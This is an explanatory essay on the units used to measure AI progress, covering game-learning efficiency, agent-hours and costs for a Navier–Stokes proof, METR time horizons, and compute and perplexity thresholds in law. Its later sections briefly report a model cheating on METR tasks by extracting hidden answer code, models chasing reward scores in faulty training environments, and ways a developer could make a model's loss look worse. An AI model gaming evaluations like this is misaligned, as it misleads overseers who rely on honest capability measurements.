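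The short test made it natural to compare programs with people, who can learn some of these games in minutes. Comparing hours of play leaves out what people knew beforehand. Kaiser and colleagues note that people already know that balls roll and bullets destroy aliens, while their program started with random actions. The comparison also counts an hour of play as equal practice for both, although a program with four-frame steps makes 15 decisions every second.

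In one sense, the program also practised for longer than two hours, because it learned to predict what the game would do next and then practised on those predictions. This simulated practice came to 15.2 million decisions, about 150 times the number it made in the real game, and would have taken nearly 12 days at normal speed. Leaving it out makes sense if real practice is the scarce resource, as with a robot that can break, but someone paying for the computing should count all of it.

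Kaiser and colleagues reported that on more than half the games, a leading rival called Rainbow needed at least twice as much real practice to match their program. After other researchers adjusted Rainbow for short training runs, each method did better on 13 of the 26 games. Much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a method designed for two hours of practice with one that its users had tuned for longer runs.

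### Eighty-eight hours or a century

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. This settled one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the proof arrived about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and that the successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once.

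If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century. The true total is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run, after a smaller group had solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. If both groups started at the same time, and the Navier–Stokes group reached full size only after the Euler result, 10,000 agents working for the last 38 hours would have put in 380,000 agent-hours, or 43 years.

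Whether the Navier–Stokes problem looks much harder than the Euler problem depends on the unit. The Euler group's nearly 100 agents used about 5,000 agent-hours. Navier–Stokes took less than twice as long in clock time, but up to 176 times as many agent-hours.

| Figure for Navier–Stokes | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| 88 hours | How soon could a result like this appear after somebody starts? |
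| 105 hours, including 17 to write and check a formal version | How soon could other people rely on it? |
| About 10,000 agents at once | How much computing capacity does it take to work this fast? |
| Up to 880,000 agent-hours | How much work did the agents do in total? |
| About 130 billion output tokens | How much did the agents write, and roughly what would that cost? |

A regulator who wants to know how much warning it would get before a sudden advance needs the 88-hour figure. But the count began after OpenAI had started training the model, so it doesn't show how long a company without such a model would need.

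The groups tried different approaches, some of which must have failed, and OpenAI passed useful ideas between them. So the century of agent time doesn't mean that one agent could have found the proof in a hundred years, or that 20,000 agents would have needed only 44 hours. An agent-hour also isn't the same as an hour of human work.

An overseer needs a price to find out who could afford such a project. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's best released model. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. That figure is the better guide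 for someone who already knows which problem can be solved. OpenAI didn't know that when it started, so $15 million better reflects what its search cost.

### Fast tokens and slow answers

Companies often advertise a model's speed in tokens per second, but a user usually cares how long a task takes. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives both on its *All Models* comparison page. It calculates the time per task by dividing the number of output tokens by the speed.

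Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same overall score at their highest settings, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. If Astra wrote 60 tokens a second and Fable wrote 120, Fable would look twice as fast, but it would take almost 11 minutes per task, while Astra would take seven and a half.

The unit also affects estimates of how fast the industry is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in raw computing operations grew only 2.6-fold. The first estimate also accounts for chips' memory and communication speed, which limit how many agents the chips can run.

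### When cheap tokens cost more

A model with cheap tokens can be expensive to use if it needs many of them and often fails. The average cost of a correct answer is:

price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

*OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, gives real figures for the last two terms. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 116,200 tokens per question and got 21.5% right. A much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. Suppose the small model's tokens cost $1 per million and the large model's cost $4.

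| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens (invented) | $1 | $4 |
| Tokens per question | 116,200 | 26,200 |
| Cost per question | $0.116 | $0.105 |
| Share of answers correct | 21.5% | 67.5% |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.54 | $0.16 |

The small model's tokens are four times cheaper, but each correct answer costs about three and a half times as much. To break even, its tokens would have to be about 14 times cheaper than the large model's. (Quoting dollars per correct answer, not correct answers per dollar, also avoids the miles-per-gallon problem.)

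The calculation leaves out the cost of recognising a correct answer. If a person checks every answer at $1 each, a correct answer costs $5.19 from the small model and $1.64 from the large one. The small model would then be more expensive even if its tokens were free.

Similar but less dramatic reversals happen with commercial models. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol on coding tasks and cost $7.09 per task, only about 15% more.

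The cost per task covers every task attempted, including the failures. Astra scored 62 on the coding index and Sol scored 55, and these scores are roughly average success rates across three tests. Dividing each model's cost per task by its success rate gives about $11.40 per solved task for Astra and $11.20 for Sol. A buyer who saw only the token prices would expect Astra to cost 150% more than Sol, but it costs only about 2% more per solved task.

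Multiplying Astra's price by its token use also gives the wrong cost per task. At two and a half times the price for a third of the tokens, each task should have cost about 17% less, but it cost 15% more. This is probably because Astra saved mostly on the cheaper kinds of token. An agent rereads the same files and instructions many times, and companies charge much less for this repeated text, called cached input.

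*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows how much the mix of token types affects cost. When a coding agent ran at low effort, cached input made up 90% of its tokens but only 27% of the cost at one company's prices. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost. An agent could halve its total tokens by cutting only cached input and still save little money. Willison's $15 million counts only output, so the full bill at public prices would have been higher.

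A model can use more tokens and still cost less per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that the newer model used roughly 10% to 30% more output tokens at the same price per token, yet cost 31% less per task at its highest setting. OpenAI had increased the discount on cached input from 90% to 95%, which probably explains at least part of the saving.

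By November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its input and output tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, so in this case the difference in token price roughly matched the saving per task.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Estimates of how fast prices fall vary even more than estimates for single models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

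In the main example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. That is about 80-fold a year, far faster than the average decline. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. An overseer who applied the example's rate to an older ability would expect it to become cheap much sooner than it probably will.

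Epoch AI, which published Roodman and Bye's research, had earlier estimated that the price per token of models that reach a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. That method misses changes in how many tokens a model uses. *Cost-of-pass* estimates, like the formula above, include both token use and failures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another, so the result still depends on the choice of tasks even with a better unit.

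*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found, from 21,024 advertised prices, that the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. After adjusting for quality, the fall was about 52% a year, still far short of 13-fold. The price per completed task stopped falling because token use by models that reason at length grew faster than token prices fell.

These results can all be true. A company that needs the same answers as last year can switch to the cheapest model that still gives them, and save about as much as Roodman and Bye suggest. A company that always moves to models with longer reasoning may save nothing, though it may get better work. But Zhu's adjustment for quality is sensitive to which tests are included. Removing the tests whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it moved the yearly price change by 0.49 on a logarithmic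 scale where the whole fall was 0.73.

The faster estimate matters more to an overseer who worries about misuse. If the price of a project like the Navier–Stokes proof fell 13-fold a year, it would drop from $6.5 million to $500,000 after one year and about $38,000 after two. Nobody has shown that such research follows the price trend for test questions, but a project's high price today is a poor reason to assume that only large companies will be able to do it in 2028.

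### The case for tokens

A serious weakness of cost per task is that it depends on which tasks someone chooses. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per task on an older version of Artificial Analysis' index, according to its page *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, and $3.26 on a later version that included multi-week office projects with thousands of files. The model and its token prices were the same. Even on the later version, the cost ranged from $0.82 to $3.26, depending on the effort level the user set.

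Tokens avoid this problem because the company's computers count them exactly, nobody has to decide whether a task succeeded, and a price per million tokens means the same thing to a law firm as to a game studio. A one-off project such as the Navier–Stokes proof has no set of similar tasks to average over, so the token count is one of the few measures of effort available. It is also less ambiguous than the number of agents, since one agent might write a page and another a thousand pages.

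But exact token counts aren't necessarily comparable, because companies divide text into tokens differently, so the same page can be a different number of tokens for two models. Buyers also can't easily check the count, because companies often hide the text a model writes while it reasons. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that when models reasoned before answering, the reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of what users paid for generated text.

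Buyers can recalculate the cost when prices change if a report gives the number of tokens of each kind used per task, their prices and the share of tasks solved, but not if it gives only a single cost per task. In either case, they can't work out from the report how many tokens their own work will take, so they may learn more by running a few dozen of their own tasks and dividing the bill by the number of usable results.

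## Hours of human work as a unit of AI capability

METR measures AI models' capability in hours of human work, a familiar unit. A model's time horizon is usually the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is expected to complete half the time. Test scores can't show further progress once models get nearly every question right, but time horizons can keep rising. They went from a couple of seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to a working week for the best models in late 2026. But readers often misunderstand the unit, partly because they think they already know what an hour of work is.

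### From a stopwatch to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, an eight-hour job, was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

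METR starts by timing professionals it hires to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no usable times for a task, experts estimate how long it would take a person.

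An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on short tasks to nearly 0% on long ones:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β (beta), sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the 2025 paper, h was 59 minutes.

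A model's success rate at its time horizon is 50% on average, but it varies widely between tasks. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As with pass@1, the average doesn't show how much of the work a user could safely hand over.

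### Why the success rate matters so much

The effect of choosing a different success rate is easiest to work out with odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, an 80% chance is 4 to 1, and a 99% chance is 99 to 1. In METR's formula, every halving of task length adds β to the natural logarithm of the odds. To find how many times a task must be halved to reach a success rate p, divide:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ β

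With an illustrative slope of 0.6, an 80% success rate takes 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 halvings, which makes the task about five times shorter. For a model with a 50% horizon of five hours, the results would be:

| Success rate | Halvings from the 50% horizon | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | All of it | 5 hours |
| 80% | 2.3 | About a fifth | 1 hour |
| 95% | 4.9 | About a thirtieth | 10 minutes |
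| 99% | 7.7 | About a two-hundredth | 1.5 minutes |

Slopes differ between models, so the chosen success rate can also affect which model looks better. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's. But its curve was flatter, with a slope of about 0.40 against 0.58, so at 80% the two models had almost the same horizon, a little under half an hour. A buyer who wants an agent for long, difficult jobs and can discard the failures would prefer Opus 4.5, but one who needs dependable work on short jobs would have no reason to choose it over GPT-5.

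Even that comparison may slightly understate Opus 4.5's ability. The curve has only two parameters, so METR can't fit the short tasks and the long tasks separately. If a model starts solving a few very long tasks, its curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it got no worse at anything.

The 99% row was calculated rather than measured. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Epoch AI extrapolated the curve anyway for the best models of early 2025 and got a 99% horizon of under a minute, compared with about an hour at 50%. The gap illustrates how much reliability matters, but the 99% figure is too uncertain for an overseer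 to put in a policy.

### What readers take the hours to mean

In January 2026, METR published a note by one of the 2025 paper's main authors about how people misread the horizon. The horizon measures the human labour that a model can replace, but a common mistake is to read it as how long the model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a five-hour horizon might need less than an hour for a task that takes a person five.

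Hours of human work on separate tasks can't be added together to make one longer task. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them at once. For the same reason, the decades of agent time behind the Navier–Stokes proof aren't a time horizon.

People also take the figures to be precise. "4 hours 49 minutes" looks exact, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author had no idea whether the true value was nearer three and a half hours or six and a half. METR later expanded its set of tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the newer estimate as about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4. The extra tasks barely changed the estimate, but they reduced the upper bound from about 11 times the lower bound to about four times.

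The improvement didn't last, because the next model was too good for the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. METR had put the figure at 14 hours 30 minutes in February, then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on March 3, which presumably explains most of the difference. A reader who saw only one of these numbers, given to the nearest half hour, couldn't have told how uncertain it was.

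Misreading a model's horizon could do the most damage when a company decides what to delegate. A company can't hand over every job shorter than a model's horizon, because the model fails half the time on jobs of that length and still fails fairly often on shorter ones. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the work left for people. The model may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

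Journalists have also misread this measure. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling, but a task that takes people twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that every doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026),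 in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so claims that a new model is a "big leap" have no firm meaning. That objection applies just as much to test scores, and it is stronger against descriptions such as "big leap" than against statements about which tasks a model can do.

### Whose hour, and at what kind of work

The number of hours a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real software problems from METR's own projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who already knew the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

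A task rated at five hours based on contractors' times might therefore take a company's own engineers between 17 minutes and an hour. METR tells readers to picture a new hire or a freelancer with little or no background in the project, but a manager who reads "five hours" will naturally picture the company's own engineers. The comparison rests on a small number of tasks, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but even the low end, a factor of five, is a bigger correction than most readers would think to make.

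Time horizons also depend on how fast the individual testers work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were all faster or slower than they should be by about as much as individual testers differ from each other.

The kind of work makes an even larger difference. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. With the same gap, a model with a five-hour software horizon would have a horizon of three to seven and a half minutes at such work. The January note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In the other direction, Epoch AI cites a rough calculation that the same method would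 have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days at chess. A regulator worried about automated hacking has good reason to look at a software horizon, but a hospital can learn very little from it about an assistant for its wards.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

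*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on the work that OpenAI and Google give their own models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives those internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The gap isn't a clean test of METR's measurements, because Naam inferred the higher horizons from a separate index of AI capability, and employees choose which jobs to pass to a model. Still, horizons should be shorter on messier work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

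### A comparison with people who also fail

A 50% success rate has no special connection to human ability, since people also fail at these tasks. A curve fitted to the attempts of METR's human testers, who set the scale, puts their 50% horizon at 98 minutes. GPT-5's is longer, so it beats the testers on the headline measure. But their success rate fell more slowly than GPT-5's as tasks got longer, so they still did better on the longest ones.

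A rival measure looks for the point where the two curves cross, which is the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the human testers. With t in minutes, the natural logarithm of the odds of success is roughly:

- people: 2.55 − 0.39 × log₂ t
- GPT-5: 4.1 − 0.58 × log₂ t

These are equal when log₂ t is 1.55 ÷ 0.19, or about 8.2, so t is a little under five hours (about four and a half without the rounding). In models released up to late 2025, this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Anyone using the rival measure to judge when AI will match people would expect it years earlier than someone using the 50% horizon.

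This seems the better question for an employer who would otherwise give the job to a person, but the answer depends heavily on how well the human testers did. The lines for Opus 4.5 and for people had almost the same slope, so they crossed only at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years.

If better-motivated people completed half of the 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that the fitted curve gives, Opus 4.5's crossing point would drop to 36 minutes, slightly below the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. That higher completion rate is plausible. Epoch AI notes that the way METR paid its testers encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they could earn money more easily.

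This problem affects METR's own horizon much less. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, since someone giving up after three hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. An error of that size is tolerable in a figure with a four-fold interval. The rival measure needs a new round of human testing, with proper incentives and much longer tasks, before an overseer could use it.

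### Whether the trend is enough

METR defends the time horizon mainly by arguing that the trend matters more than any single value. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, with an interval of 171 to 249 days, which is far narrower than the interval for any one model's horizon. The errors are largely shared across models. If METR picked tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, and the growth rate would stay the same. Even a tenfold error in all the horizons would shift a forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or about two years at that rate.

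Later checks mostly support exponential growth in time horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The 80% horizon was much shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. Nguyen and Fithian question what each step of the growth means, but they don't dispute that it is exponential.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend line. According to the January note, most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in estimating how long they take people could distort the recent trend. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

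The newest figures depend heavily on those longer tasks. In May 2026, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. In June, METR (2026) reported a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. For example, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating.

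*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update. According to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. The update also covered work that a program can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

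These figures support the defence in one respect, because the direction was right and the original forecast was, if anything, too slow. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 40 hours in November 2026 to 167 would take about seven months at the new rate and 14 at the old one. Either rate would bring the date forward to 2027 or early 2028, even if the 40-hour figure is about a quarter too high.

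A government planning for the next few years can use a trend like that without knowing any model's exact horizon. An overseer deciding this month whether to approve or restrict a model needs that model's own horizon, which the trend can't give. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from less than one working day to more than eight.

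## Training loss and computing operations as units for limits on AI

A time horizon is too uncertain to serve as a legal limit. Lawmakers have instead used the number of computing operations used to train a model, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure both precisely. But once a rule depends on either number, developers have a reason to change it without changing what the model can do.

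### Training operations

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

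The exponents 25 and 26 look almost the same, but the American threshold is ten times as high. A common rule of thumb for the operations in the main stage of training is:

6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is well over the EU's threshold but less than half of the American one.

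A developer can calculate the number of training operations before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what counts as a success or an incident. But the same number of operations produces a better model every year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

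A fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get the same result with fewer computing operations. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, developers in 2025 needed about 44 times fewer operations for the same result than in 2019. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, but at that pace, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset less than four years of progress. The pace could be quite different for large models, because the experiment used about ten million times fewer operations than the American threshold.

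A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't a "frontier model" under California's definition, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, so this exclusion matters more for a developer that would publish only what the law requires. The count for one training run also leaves out the company's earlier experiments and the computing it uses to generate training data. Kaplan considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting a company's total computing might restrict its research more than limiting each run.

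### Loss and perplexity

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. Loss measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each step, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm and drops the minus sign. The loss is the average of the results. With invented probabilities, and each word as one token:

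| Next token | Probability from the model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| really | 50% | 0.69 |
| like | 25% | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 40% | 0.92 |
| Average | | 1.00 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.7 here. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity" because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

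*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

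A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 looks small for the difference between a chatbot that often failed at school mathematics and a model that does original research. The loss fell by 23%, the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%, and the probability of a whole 1,000-token file rose by a factor of about 10^100. These three figures describe the same improvement, and an overseer cannot tell from any of them what the model can now do.

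The average also doesn't show which tokens the model got better at predicting. Much of any computer program is easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated names, and some of it is impossible to predict, such as a programmer's choice of a new name. Suppose six tokens in every hundred depend on understanding what the program is for. If a model raised the probability it gave each of those tokens from 1% to 50% and didn't improve on the other 94, its loss would fall by 0.23. So a seemingly slight change in the average could reflect a very large improvement on the tokens that depend on understanding.

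### The proposal for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to commit not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

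Loss is useful for setting limits because it sums up broad ability in one number and keeps falling after models reach the top scores on ordinary tests. It might also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning, which may itself carry risks.

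The decision may be urgent. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, or in nearly a year and a half at the old rate.

Some of the acceleration could be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text. According to the post, an artefact is unlikely. However, improvement in capability scores hasn't sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss, so a given fall in loss may not always bring the same gain in ability.

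### What a loss limit would miss

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most obvious is that it doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
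|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 15.5 points. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller difference. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively.

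In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on training loss. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download), released between January 2025 and July 2026, to fit a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and its loss before reinforcement learning. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%).

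If that applied to the leading companies, a year of progress would take about two years under a limit on loss, or between 16 months and nearly three years given the interval. Ivanov points out that halving the speed could still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount. But the 52% depends on its denominator. Epoch AI's own estimate for the frontier is 16.6 points a year, and 6.9 is 42% of that.

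The result is also far from certain to hold under a limit. The developers of these 19 models were free to improve pretraining, and most presumably put much effort into it. Under a limit, they would move that effort to reinforcement learning and to letting models reason for longer, so progress at a fixed loss could be faster than in the data. This is why Ivanov describes a halving as the most a limit could achieve.

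### Making a number look worse

Kaplan next objects that developers could game a loss limit, as they already game benchmarks. Under the limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it is, which is much easier than making it look better, as companies want to do on benchmarks.

In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z gives every token containing it a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite, but the model could still be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to make the model set aside 10% of its probability at every step for a meaningless token. This would multiply every real token's probability by 0.9 and add 0.105 (−ln 0.9) to the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.69 would appear to have a loss of about 0.80. Software could delete the meaningless token whenever customers used the model, and the model's answers would be as good as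 before.

An inspector with access to the model should catch that. Kaplan is more concerned about ordinary engineering choices that nobody could call cheating. Developers can change how they adjust the learning rate (the size of each correction) near the end of pretraining, add a second training goal alongside prediction, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Any of these could raise the loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company loses no revenue by raising it.

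A capability index is harder to push down, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. That seems right for models a company sells, but it is less convincing for models it uses only internally, where no customer would notice a low score. Scores also depend on how the company sets up the test. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude models ran in their best internal configurations, while OpenAI's models ran as the public can use them.

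### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous, because companies would start from smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning. They could also move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments. If the rewards in one of them are badly designed, heavy training can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing what its developers wanted. According to 机器之心, Anthropic links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

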